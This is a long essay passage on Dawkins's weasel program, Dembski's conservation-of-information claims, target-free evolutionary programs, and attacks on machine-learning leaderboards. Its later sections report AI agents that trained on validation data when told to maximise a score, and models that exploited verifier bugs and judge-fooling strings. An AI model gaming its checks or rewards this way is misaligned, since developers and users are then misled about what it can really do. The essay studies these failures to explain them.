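Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist, accepts much of Dembski and Marks's description but rejects their conclusion. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009), he works through an example with about 124 bits of active information. He says that in their picture the information is already in the fitness surface, meaning the way fitness changes from one genotype to its neighbours. Natural selection transfers this information into the genome rather than creating it. Felsenstein observes that on this view natural selection works, and a designer's only remaining role is to have arranged the surface in advance.

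Felsenstein and English returned to the subject in 2015. Dembski and Marks credit English with a 1999 law called "conservation of information", under which it is futile to try to design an optimizer that is better than others on all problems. Ewert pointed out in reply that Felsenstein and English did not dispute any of the theorems. Felsenstein agrees in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), but says that the disagreement is over what follows from the theorems.

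He argues that the theorems average over many "crazy" searches, including some that ignore fitness or prefer genotypes of lower fitness. Organisms that reproduce, and whose fitness affects how many offspring they leave, can't behave like that. Their existence rules out most of the searches in the average, without anyone having chosen among them. The laws of physics rule out more of them. Forces weaken with distance, so many genes hardly interact, and a small change in the genome usually has a limited effect on fitness. The fitness surface is therefore smoother than one with scores assigned at random.

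Felsenstein says that selection would beat a blind search even on a very rough surface. That is true if the blind search ignores fitness. But if fitness values are completely random, the no free lunch theorem applies, and sampling genotypes blindly and keeping the best one would work as well as selection. To show that selection beats every kind of blind search, he therefore needs the surface to be somewhat smooth, and he gives good physical reasons to expect that it is.

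Ewert answers that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as birds. He says that one must assume a suitable fitness landscape as well as selection, copying and mutation, and so must appeal to something beyond Darwinism, such as laws or self-organization. Felsenstein also accepts this, but says that the laws may be just the laws of physics and the self-organization just reproduction.

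### The "law" in 2025 and 2026

Dembski now presents conservation of information as a law of nature. In September 2025 he announced a 58-page monograph, "The Law of Conservation of Information: Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal sympathetic to intelligent design. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics because both state what can't happen. Other scientists have looked for a law that explains how complex order builds up, whereas his describes and measures the obstacles to it.

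Dembski gave a simpler version in January 2026, in ID the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information*. He says that the information that comes out of a search can never exceed the information that went in. His example is a search for one well-hidden Easter egg in an enormous field. Someone who knows where the egg is could direct you to it, but you would then have to explain how that person gave the right directions out of all the possible ones. If they used a map, you would have to explain why its X was in the right place. Each explanation moves the improbability back a step without reducing it. Dembski distinguishes this argument from the no free lunch theorems, which he calls related, and from the physicists' idea that a complete description of the present would let one reconstruct the past.

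In the same interview he recalls a television discussion with Eugenie Scott, then head of the NCSE. By his account, she compared natural selection to a technician who stands behind the typing monkey and whites out its mistakes. He asks, fairly, how the technician knew what to white out. Her image is another latching version of the weasel program, but the same question applies to the score in Dawkins's own version.

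The egg hunt works as an illustration because the directions come from a person and could have been wrong. But a dog could find a chocolate egg by smell. The scent spreads outwards from the egg, so it is strongest nearby, and if someone moved the egg, the scent would lead to the new place. Nobody has to pick the right scent trail from all the possible ones, because the egg produces it. In the same way, organisms get information about their environment from its effects on them.

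Dembski could reply that a world where smells spread like this is only one of many possible worlds. That may be so, but the question would then be why the laws of nature are as they are. A contributor to a Peaceful Science forum thread on the monograph suggests that Dembski's argument is really about this kind of fine-tuning, not evolution.

Roy, who started the thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, disputes the monograph's opening claim that someone first had to program in whatever information an evolutionary algorithm puts out. Roy asks how programmers could put in a solution they don't know. Another contributor, evidently Felsenstein, complains that Dembski portrays him as arguing that all fitness surfaces are smooth, when he claims only that many are much smoother than random ones.

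The thread also discusses a word game from the monograph. Dembski reports that an exhaustive search of a standard computer dictionary found no evolutionary path from A to HYMN, ENVY, TOFU, OBEY or IDOL. Forum members soon found routes using a larger vocabulary, such as A, O, OF, OFF, TOFF, TOFU. His result was about one dictionary, so these routes don't refute it, but they show how much such results depend on which intermediate forms the modeller allows. Biologists have the same difficulty with real genomes, and they have no complete list of the sequences that work.

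Supporters still build on the principle. According to Peaceful Science's *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, a 2026 paper by Ewert and Douglas Axe on how RNA sequences fold starts from it. The reviewer calls the principle an invention of Dembski's that nobody outside intelligent design uses. The 2009 paper's practical advice is easier to accept. Dembski and Marks ask anyone who reports a successful evolutionary simulation to state how hard the problem would be for a blind search and how much knowledge of the problem the program contains. Dawkins met the first request by giving the odds against random typing. The second is simple to meet for a program whose target is a line of text, but much harder for one with no written target.

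## Do programs without a written target escape the objection?

A program that stores no finished answer escapes the objection that it was given the answer, though a programmer still has to write the rule that scores the candidates. The weasel program scores a string by its resemblance to a stored sentence. Other programs score a candidate by how well it does a task, such as connecting several towns with as little road as possible. A programmer can write that kind of rule without knowing which candidate will do best. According to *Genetic Algorithms for Uncommonly Dense Software Engineers* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006), most evolutionary programs in research and industry have no fixed target.

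In 1997, Elsberry asked Dembski where information enters a program that finds a short route through 100 cities without a written target. In a 1999 piece that The Panda's Thumb quotes, Elsberry wrote that he had ruled out every possible point of entry, and that Dembski had ignored the case and kept using the weasel as his example.

The programs that people have offered as replies differ in how much they store, and some of them still contain part of the answer.

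### Biomorphs

Dawkins's alternative was the biomorphs, branching figures that a person breeds by choosing among them by eye. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls, "You could breed anything you like."

That freedom makes the biomorphs a weak reply. A user who wants a scorpion can pick the most scorpion-like figure every time, and then there is a target, though it is in the user's head rather than the computer. In Dawkins's favour, although he chose at every step, he wasn't looking for insects when he got his first one. In a comment on *Revived from near extinction*, a website based on his code, he says he was surprised by how quickly the figures could leave the original tree shape.

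Dawkins did decide which figures were possible. The original nine genes allow a fixed range of shapes, and a series of single mutations can turn any one into any other. He later added seven more genes by hand, including some for body segments and for symmetry, and could then breed figures like flowers and butterflies. In a later program he wrote with Ted Kaehler of Apple, changes as large as a new segment arose during the run without his adding them.

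### Text without a preset phrase

In *Can An Evolutionary Process Create English Text?* (2008), the computer scientist David Bailey describes an experiment that evolves strings of letters, as the weasel program does, but without a target phrase. Each run starts with 1,024 random strings of 64 characters, which the program compares with the text of Dickens's *Great Expectations*. At each position in a string, it finds the longest sequence of characters, up to 16, that also occurs somewhere in the novel. The string's score is the sum of these lengths.

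The best strings then swap four-character pieces with others, and random mutations change, insert or delete characters. After 10,000 rounds, the program keeps only the highest-scoring string. Bailey ran it 24,576 times on a parallel computer.

Much of the output is misspelt or meaningless, but some of it reads like a fragment of a Victorian novel. Bailey gave students a quiz of 20 passages, half by Dickens and half by the program. The 66 sets of answers were right about 61% of the time, and guessing would average 50%. The passage "a separation to be made for the desolater, like the man he was" was identified as computer-made in only 17 of the 66. The quiz favoured the program somewhat, because at least seven of the program's ten passages came from Bailey's list of high scorers.

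Bailey's program stores an entire novel and scores strings by their resemblance to it. Bailey says that the score has no specific future target. It is true that there is no single target, and no two of the 24,576 strings share more than 17 characters in a row. But any of the novel's nearly one million 64-character extracts would get the highest possible score, which works out at 904 if matches near the end of a string are cut short. The best string that Bailey prints scores 862, and none of his strings reproduces an extract exactly.

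The experiment therefore falls between the two kinds of scoring. The program combines stored fragments in new ways, producing some real words that don't appear in the novel, such as "baroness" and "migration". But it doesn't test whether a string means anything. Bailey noticed that the correct spelling of a word often arose during a run and then disappeared because it didn't raise the score.

Bailey also tried to measure whether the output contained anything new. It took up 541,297 bytes when compressed with a standard utility, about 47% more than the program and the novel together. But compressed size measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish is very unpredictable. By a rough estimate, the same amount of the random text that the runs began with would take up about 800,000 bytes, so by this measure selection reduced the information. Bailey concedes that a program that gives the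 same output every time it runs can't, strictly speaking, create information.

### Steiner networks

Dave Thomas, a physicist and mathematician who leads a sceptics' group in New Mexico, chose a geometry problem to answer the objection to the weasel program. Steiner's problem is to connect a set of points with the shortest network of straight lines, which may meet at extra junctions between the points. For the four corners of a rectangle, the answer looks like a bow tie, with two junctions inside the rectangle and five lines that meet at 120 degrees.

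Thomas first gave his program five fixed points. As he explained on The Panda's Thumb in July 2006, the program represents each network as a string of 62 symbols that record how many extra junctions it has (up to four), where they are, and which points and junctions have lines between them. There are about 7 × 10^34 possibilities. A network's score is its total length, or 100,000 units if it leaves any of the five points unconnected, and lower scores are better. The program breeds about 2,000 networks at a time for a few hundred generations.

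The program nearly always arrived at one of about a dozen compact designs. One run in 200 found the shortest possible network, which has three extra junctions and is 1,212 units long. Another 9% of runs produced a simpler network of 1,217 units with two extra junctions. Thomas calls the near misses MacGyvers, after a television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand. The best of them is 0.4% longer than the shortest network, so selection favored the shortest network over it only slightly.

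He also checked that the program produced compact networks because it rewarded shorter ones. When he rewarded longer networks, or ignored length, it didn't produce compact ones. In another test, he added a finished design to the first generation. The design was 1,403 units long and worked as a soap film, but it had never evolved in the program. Shorter networks replaced it after about a dozen generations.

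John Bracht, who heard Thomas present the program in 2001 and later worked on a simulation with Dembski, objected that the program selected what Thomas wanted, which was short networks that connected all the points. Dembski told Thomas that he was "front-loading" the solution. Salvador Cordova, who wrote for Dembski's blog, compared the scoring rule to a T-shirt with a bull's-eye on it, and argued that someone who shoots at the shirt can't claim not to have been aiming at the person wearing it.

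The scoring rule does determine the answer, because the shortest network is by definition the one that scores best. But the rule doesn't contain the answer, just as "the tallest person in Norway" refers to one person even if you don't know who it is. The weasel program's target phrase, by contrast, spells out the string the program has to reach.

Thomas replied that a program with an explicitly specified answer would be unlikely to succeed only once in 200 runs. This is a poor argument, since a weasel program has the whole phrase in memory and can still fail if its mutation rate is high. He found much better evidence by accident the following month, while preparing a new problem with six points in a grid. Thomas (2010), in *War of the Weasels*, recalls expecting the answer to be two bow ties, one above the other, with a total length of 1,839 units. After a night of 300 runs, the program had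 found much shorter networks. In the best of them, the bow ties were twisted and joined by a bent line down the middle. This was the correct solution, and he couldn't have put it into the program because he hadn't thought of it.

Thomas then published the problem as a public challenge. The Panda's Thumb (2006) quotes Cordova dismissing the earlier program as "software theatrics". Cordova held that the answer was in the scoring rule, so Thomas invited him to read it from the code. Cordova worked from geometry instead and submitted the second-best network. Fifteen other people found the best one, as did two separately written evolutionary programs. The contest shows that a person can have the scoring rule without knowing the answer.

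Cordova also wrote a program to expose the trick. He said that it could add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 without anyone specifying the answer. Thomas found that it steered its candidates towards the list of numbers from 251 to 750, then added them up and doubled the total to get 500,500. This was a weasel program with numbers instead of letters. It failed as a parody of Thomas's program, but it shows that a program can have a target that is hard to see.

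### The 2012 reply

Ewert, Dembski and Marks published a detailed reply in *BIO-Complexity*. In its abstract, which appears in *Memo to physicist David Thomas* (2012), they attribute the program's success to Thomas's own knowledge. They say he restricted the range of solutions, strengthened selection, and chose an encoding that made useful exchanges between networks more likely. Thomas had challenged critics to identify the lines of code that sneaked the answer in, and they pointed to lines in his Fortran version that ensure every starting network has at least two extra junctions.

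This is a hint, because the best five-point network has three extra junctions, but the hint is small. If all the numbers from zero to four were otherwise equally likely, excluding zero and one would supply less than one bit of information. It wouldn't specify where the junctions go or what they connect. Despite the hint, about a quarter of Thomas's runs ended with no extra junctions.

In 2016, Thomas wrote on The Panda's Thumb that the Fortran version had also placed junctions near the centre, and that he had removed this feature from a faster version because it was unnecessary. This answers a complaint about where the junctions start, but not the one about how many there are.

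The 2012 paper also argues that random guessing soon finds the shortest network without extra junctions, so a program deserves little credit for finding it. In the five-point problem, that network is 1,246 units long. Thomas points out that his program found shorter networks, of 1,224, 1,217 and 1,212 units, and that the paper wrongly describes two of his near misses as longer than 1,246. Marks reasonably argues that a five-point problem is easy by the standards of the field, but a problem's difficulty has no bearing on whether its solution was in the program beforehand.

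### Binding sites in ev

In 2000 the molecular biologist Thomas Schneider published ev, a program whose target is partly written down. The program models binding sites, the short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to control genes. The simulated protein has to recognise these sites and ignore other DNA.

Each of the 64 organisms in ev has a genome of 256 bases, part of which encodes a recogniser. The recogniser moves along the genome, adding up the weights for six bases at a time, and marks a binding site if the total is high enough. The program holds a list of 16 positions where sites should be, and counts each missed or false site as a mistake. The half of the population with the fewest mistakes breeds.

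The list of positions is a stored target, and the program scores organisms by how closely their output matches it. But the program doesn't store the DNA sequence that should appear at those positions or the weights that would recognise it. The sequence and the weights evolve together, and different runs can arrive at different solutions.

Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, argue that ev succeeds because of what its design supplies. They count five sources of active information:

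- a recogniser that tends to mark either very few positions or nearly all of them
- a count of mistakes, which shows whether an organism is getting closer
- repeated tries
- the process of discarding bad mutations and keeping good ones
- a mutation rate within the range that works

Montañez and colleagues have strong evidence that the recogniser is suited to sparse sites. It marks no sites in about 0.15% of random genomes, whereas the chance would be 1 in 2^256 if a coin toss decided each position. When they chose the required sites by coin toss, so that about half the positions in the second half of the genome were sites, the success rate within 100,000 queries fell from 91% to 5%. Being suited to sparse sites isn't obviously a fault in a model of binding sites, which are sparse in real genomes too.

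The list also includes selection itself, which discards bad mutations and keeps good ones. Schneider set out to test this process, so finding that it contributes to the result supports him.

Montañez and colleagues also compared ev with a simpler method that changes one base in a single genome and keeps the change unless the result is worse. The simpler method took 10,601 queries on average, against 63,568 for ev. They describe it as about 700 times more efficient, but these figures give a factor of six. The simpler method also works by mutation and selection, with one parent and one offspring at a time, and a similar method needs fewer queries on the weasel phrase too.

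Schneider replied that ev includes selection and that he had never claimed it was an unguided search. He also said that his critics had measured the wrong thing, because he was interested in how much information the DNA at the binding sites contains, meaning how far its sequence departs from random. This starts at zero and rises to about 4 bits per site, the amount needed to pick out 16 positions from 256. When he turned selection off after 1,000 generations, the information decayed.

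In Schneider's view, the environment determines how many sites an organism needs, and selection transfers that information into the genome. Marks agreed in 2011 that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. They therefore disagree little about what ev does, but they dispute whether to call the information new when it already existed in the environment and is new only to the genome.

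### Searches that ignore the phrase

The vowel-counting search does badly at finding the weasel line. *Weasel Ware* calls this type of search proximity neutral because it ranks strings by some property of their own rather than by their closeness to the target phrase. The lab also offers partially neutral searches, which use some information about the phrase indirectly. These do better than the neutral searches but worse than the usual method.

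Thomas's program is also proximity neutral in the lab's sense, because it ranks networks by length and doesn't compare them with a stored network. It produces short networks because length is what matters in Steiner's problem.

No such property is likely to be a good guide to the weasel line, because the line is the right answer only because Dawkins chose it. But a short network or a working binding site can be better than another without anyone having chosen it. The failure of the neutral searches therefore doesn't show that selection needs a stored answer to find something that works.

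### What the programmer still supplies

When a search has no stored answer, its programmer still decides what the candidates can be, how they vary and which ones count as better. Evolution News and Views' *Applied Darwinism* (2012) contends that such programs beat random guessing only when someone who understands the problem has tailored them to it. That reasonably describes Thomas's program, which can only draw networks. But he tailored it to a type of problem rather than to one solution, so it also worked on a set of points for which he had the wrong answer in mind.

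A program without a written target still can't account for its starting conditions. The philosopher Dallas Willard makes a similar point about nature in *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, where he says that natural selection needs a great deal of order, and some kind of life, before it can operate. This is a serious question about the origin of life, but it is separate from the objection about a stored target.

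Thomas's scoring rule also stays the same throughout a run, whereas environments change. Chapman's *Shakespeare, Evolution, and Weasels* describes a program in which imaginary weasels gain calories by stopping near food and lose them by travelling. An "Earthquake" button moves the food, and later generations adapt to the new positions. Chapman admits that the food positions are a built-in target, but the program does not store the best route between them, and the weasels still evolve efficient routes. In many runs, they also evolve extra stops where there is no food. These stops are Steiner junctions, which shorten the journey.

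Dembski's measures of information don't distinguish these cases from the original weasel. Active information counts any improvement in the odds, whether it comes from a stored phrase or from measuring a network. His older measure, complex specified information, requires an outcome to be extremely improbable, with a threshold of 500 bits. In a 2020 article excerpted by NMSR, the sceptics' group he leads, Thomas objects that a program certain to succeed therefore scores zero. By the same reckoning, his own success in one run out of 200 scores less than 8 bits. If a result is no longer improbable once a program can produce it reliably, no reliable program could pass the test.

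The remaining objection is that the scoring rule directs the search. This is true of all these programs and of AI systems that search for proofs and test each attempt with a checker. But whoever writes the rule need not know the result. Dembski discusses an example in *No Free Lunch*, in a passage quoted by The Panda's Thumb. Edward Altshuler and Derek Linden used an evolutionary program to design a wire antenna that would radiate equally well in all directions above the ground. Contrary to expectations, no neat, symmetrical shape worked, and the best designs were zigzag tangles. Dembski calls this remarkable, but says that the fitness function "readily supplies" the information in the antenna. The function specified how the antenna should perform, but did not describe a shape that would perform that way.

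## How much of a hidden answer can be recovered from its score?

With enough tries, a hidden answer can be recovered completely from its score. The weasel program recovers a sentence this way, and people can use a similar method to recover the answers to a machine-learning contest. In a typical contest, the organiser gives entrants examples labelled with the right answers to learn from, and a test set whose labels stay secret. Entrants submit guesses for the test set, and a public leaderboard shows what fraction they got right. The scores are meant to show whether an entrant's model has learned the task, but an entrant can also use them to work out the labels without learning the task.

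The weasel program could enter such a contest. Suppose the test has 28 questions with 27 possible answers each, and the answer key is METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The entry METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL would get 24 of the 28 right, an accuracy of 86%. An accuracy of a on n questions means n(1 − a) errors, which is the Hamming distance between the entry and the key. A leaderboard that reports accuracy therefore gives the same information as the error count that the weasel program uses. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, use this equivalence to treat the contest as a version of Mastermind, the board game in which a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs.

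### Recovering the labels

Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant can submit any set of answers, change one, and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was, so each change settles one answer. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, a 2019 paper on fooling neural networks, states that n entries are always enough to recover n answers. It also quotes a lower limit, which implies that no method can guarantee recovering all 10,000 answers in fewer than 753 entries.

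An entrant with only a few hundred tries can do better by testing all the labels at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe the following attack:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

A random set of 10,000 answers gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The sets that score above 50% average about 50.4%. If someone enters 400 sets, about 200 will score above 50%, and the majority answer among those is right about 54.5% of the time. The entrant can also reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and include them in the vote, which doubles the number of votes and raises the accuracy to about 56%.

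The table compares the methods on 10,000 questions. Accuracy on fresh questions stays at 50% for every method, because the scores contain no information about questions outside the test.

| Entries | One answer changed at a time | Vote of the above-chance sets | Vote with the below-chance sets reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 52% | 54.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 58% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
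| 10,000 | 100% | 71.4% | 78.8% |

The vote's advantage over chance grows roughly with the square root of the number of entries, so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Changing one answer at a time gives steady gains and eventually overtakes the vote.

The vote works even though no random set inherits anything from another, because the entrant records the good sets and combines them at the end. This takes the place of inheritance in the weasel program. Acharya and Suresh prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, an entrant gains nothing by choosing later queries based on earlier scores, as long as the final answer uses all of them.

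Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score improved steadily while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. The contest site Kaggle rounds its scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt calculate that rounding protects the labels only if the test has more than about 10 billion of them.

Acharya and Suresh show that with few entries, the advantage over chance shrinks with the square root of the number of possible answers to each question. With many entries, it depends only on the ratio of entries to questions, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

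### A contest entry with no model

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered the labels of a real contest. Entrants sorted cervical images into three categories, and the first stage scored their entries on all 512 test images. The score was log-loss, which depends on the probability the entrant gave each correct label. It reveals more about the labels than an error count does, because the entrant can choose the probabilities so that different sets of labels produce different scores.

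Whitehill worked through the images in small batches, eventually six at a time. Six images have 729 possible combinations of labels, and Whitehill chose probabilities that gave each combination a different score. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a perfect score and fourth place out of 848, without training a model on any scans. The final ranking used a larger test set, and those 512 images made up only a quarter of it. Whitehill had no information about the rest, and the entry fell to 225th.

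The usual safeguard, which Kaggle used here, is to withhold some labels until the contest closes. This protects the prize money, but the public leaderboard can still be badly wrong until then.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is meant to keep the public leaderboard accurate too. It reports a new, rounded score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

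This works because a score can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times. With a margin of 5 percentage points, it can improve at most about 20 times, no matter how many entries someone submits. The entrant learns only which entries set a record and what the records were, which is far too little to determine thousands of labels. Revealing only records especially weakens the voting attack. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random sets of answers would on average beat all the earlier ones, so the entrant would have six or seven votes to combine instead of 200.

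The Ladder guarantees that the best displayed score is close to the true accuracy of the best entry so far, but this guarantee doesn't cover the other entries. For k entries and n labels, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an attack on an ordinary leaderboard can produce an error on the order of √(k/n).

With 10,000 labels and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the displayed scores for 400 entries are within about 16 points of the truth. That is a weak guarantee, given that the simple voting attack inflates an ordinary leaderboard by only 4.5 points. But it hardly weakens with more entries. For a million entries the figure is about 19 points, whereas 10,000 entries are enough to recover every label from an ordinary leaderboard. In Blum and Hardt's experiments the Ladder did much better than the guarantee requires,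 and the attack produced only a small bias. When they rescored 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest with the Ladder, the rankings barely changed.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant opens. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still overfit severely when the test set is small. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the error bound shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

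Many AI benchmarks now report several scores, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that this allows many more records. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. Each model is the best under some weighting of the two tasks. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of entries, as it would without the Ladder's restriction.

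They also ran a version of the voting attack on four benchmarks for language models. Each entry sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and the final entry followed the majority of the successful entries. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials. The average rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

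Both leaderboards hid most of the results, but neither required a minimum improvement. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of half a percentage point cut the rate from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with several.

### Choosing the luckiest model

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, has no answer key to recover. Visitors ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But a company that tests many models there and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. This resembles one generation of the weasel program, with 27 copies and one winner, except that the score is noisy, so the winner may not be the best.

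To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but someone who picks the highest score exploits that noise. If those margins, roughly 20 points either way, are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

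LMArena itself estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and adds that the bias fades as new votes come in. The two figures are compatible, because luck matters less with more votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, of 50 to 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked from the reply, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between the variants. This criticism is fair, because a leaderboard is partly meant to find the variant that really is best. LMArena has promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

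Collecting fresh votes removes the effect of luck from a model's score, but not the advantage of having trained on the kind of question that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model on a set of 500 Arena questions. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that an AI judged those 500 questions, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have responded. Either way, the model became better at a narrow kind of question without recovering any hidden answers, so this is a problem of training on a proxy.

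### Most entrants don't guess blindly

The comparison with the weasel program does not hold for ordinary entrants, who learn from labelled examples and mostly use the score to choose between a few models. The score therefore gives them very little information about the hidden labels.

Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little sign of severe overfitting. They also cite tests of image classifiers on newly collected pictures, where accuracy fell but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores usually move together, though some contests show large gaps. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is limited because people who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another reason,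 according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models built for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so choosing between them gives less opportunity to exploit the quirks of the test set.

AI agents that do machine-learning research behave much the same way, at least by default. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models for eight tasks while telling them only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. A limit of 50 entries and seven records allows only about 14 million possible histories of feedback up to the seventh record, or 24 bits. The key to 5,000 yes-or-no questions is 5,000 bits long, so the agents can't have succeeded by recovering the answers.

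The result was different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples used for scoring and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given a short description of the method, but no access to those examples, could not reproduce the gains.

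Entrants can also overfit slightly without trying to. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reviews the decisions behind one contest entry and reports that the large improvements on the public leaderboard held up on the private one, but the small ones did not. It estimates that a public gain of 0.003 points had only a 60 to 70% chance of being real. An entrant who keeps every such gain will keep some changes that suited the public labels only by chance.

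## What does the objection imply for AI trained on a fixed proxy?

If Dawkins had mistyped the last word of his target as MEASEL, the weasel program would have reached METHINKS IT IS LIKE A MEASEL as quickly as the real line, because its speed doesn't depend on which phrase it is given. If it then kept running, it would reject the correct line whenever that line turned up. With 100 copies per generation and a mutation rate of 5%, about one generation in 20 would include Shakespeare's line. That copy would score 27 out of 28, while about 25 of the others would be exact copies of the misspelt parent and score 28. The chance that a generation contains no exact copy is about 3 in 10 trillion, so the correct line would practically never be selected.

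Dawkins wanted a line from *Hamlet*, and the stored string was his proxy target. A proxy is a measurable score that an optimizer works on in place of what its designer wants. AI developers use proxies too, such as the number of answers that match a key or the number of tests a computer program passes. The objection that a fixed target gives the weasel program its answer suggests that AI training optimizes the score as written, including any mistakes in it, and that training can't produce anything the designer didn't put in. The evidence supports the first conclusion, with a qualification, but not the second.

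### Targets that nobody can read in advance

Dawkins could have caught the misspelling by reading one line of code. The best-scoring string is the one stored in memory, so he would have known exactly what the program would produce. AI developers can seldom do this. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of mistakes in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model writes answers and an automatic checker, the verifier, marks each one right or wrong.

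Some of the verifiers' mistakes are simple slips. One audit found a maths checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more, an error that a close reading of the code could have revealed. Tests for computer programs are harder to judge by reading, because a developer can understand every test and still not foresee which wrong programs will pass them all. An automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming tasks, got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

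If the verifier is itself a language model, there is no target to read, so researchers have to discover by experiment what it will accept. Some of these judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. One team searched for strings that fooled its judges and retrained the judges to reject them. This prevented the training collapses the strings had caused, but a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Changing MEASEL to WEASEL fixes the weasel program's target for good, but nobody knows how many errors remain in a learned judge.

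### The score as written

A widely used training method called GRPO works a little like one generation of the weasel program. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, each gets an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6 each. The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. They don't mention the weasel program, so the comparison with a misspelt target is not theirs.

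Random verifier mistakes do less harm than one might expect. If the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, but it still points in the right direction as long as J is positive. One team reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the team reversed 30%.

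Consistent mistakes can be much worse, depending on how easily the optimizer finds them. Suppose a bug in the weasel program gave full marks to any string that began with Q. At the settings above, a copy would acquire that Q after about six generations on average and get full marks with most of the line still wrong. If the bug required eight Qs at the start, the program would almost certainly reach the *Hamlet* line without ever triggering the bug.

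Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. A model trained with a sound verifier got 85.6% of arithmetic tasks right. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

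So training favors the answers that score highest under the score as written, but only among those the model tries. Some flaws go unexploited. In one study, faulty tests for simple programming exercises raised the training reward by about 8 points, but the model's accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

### Recognising an answer without containing it

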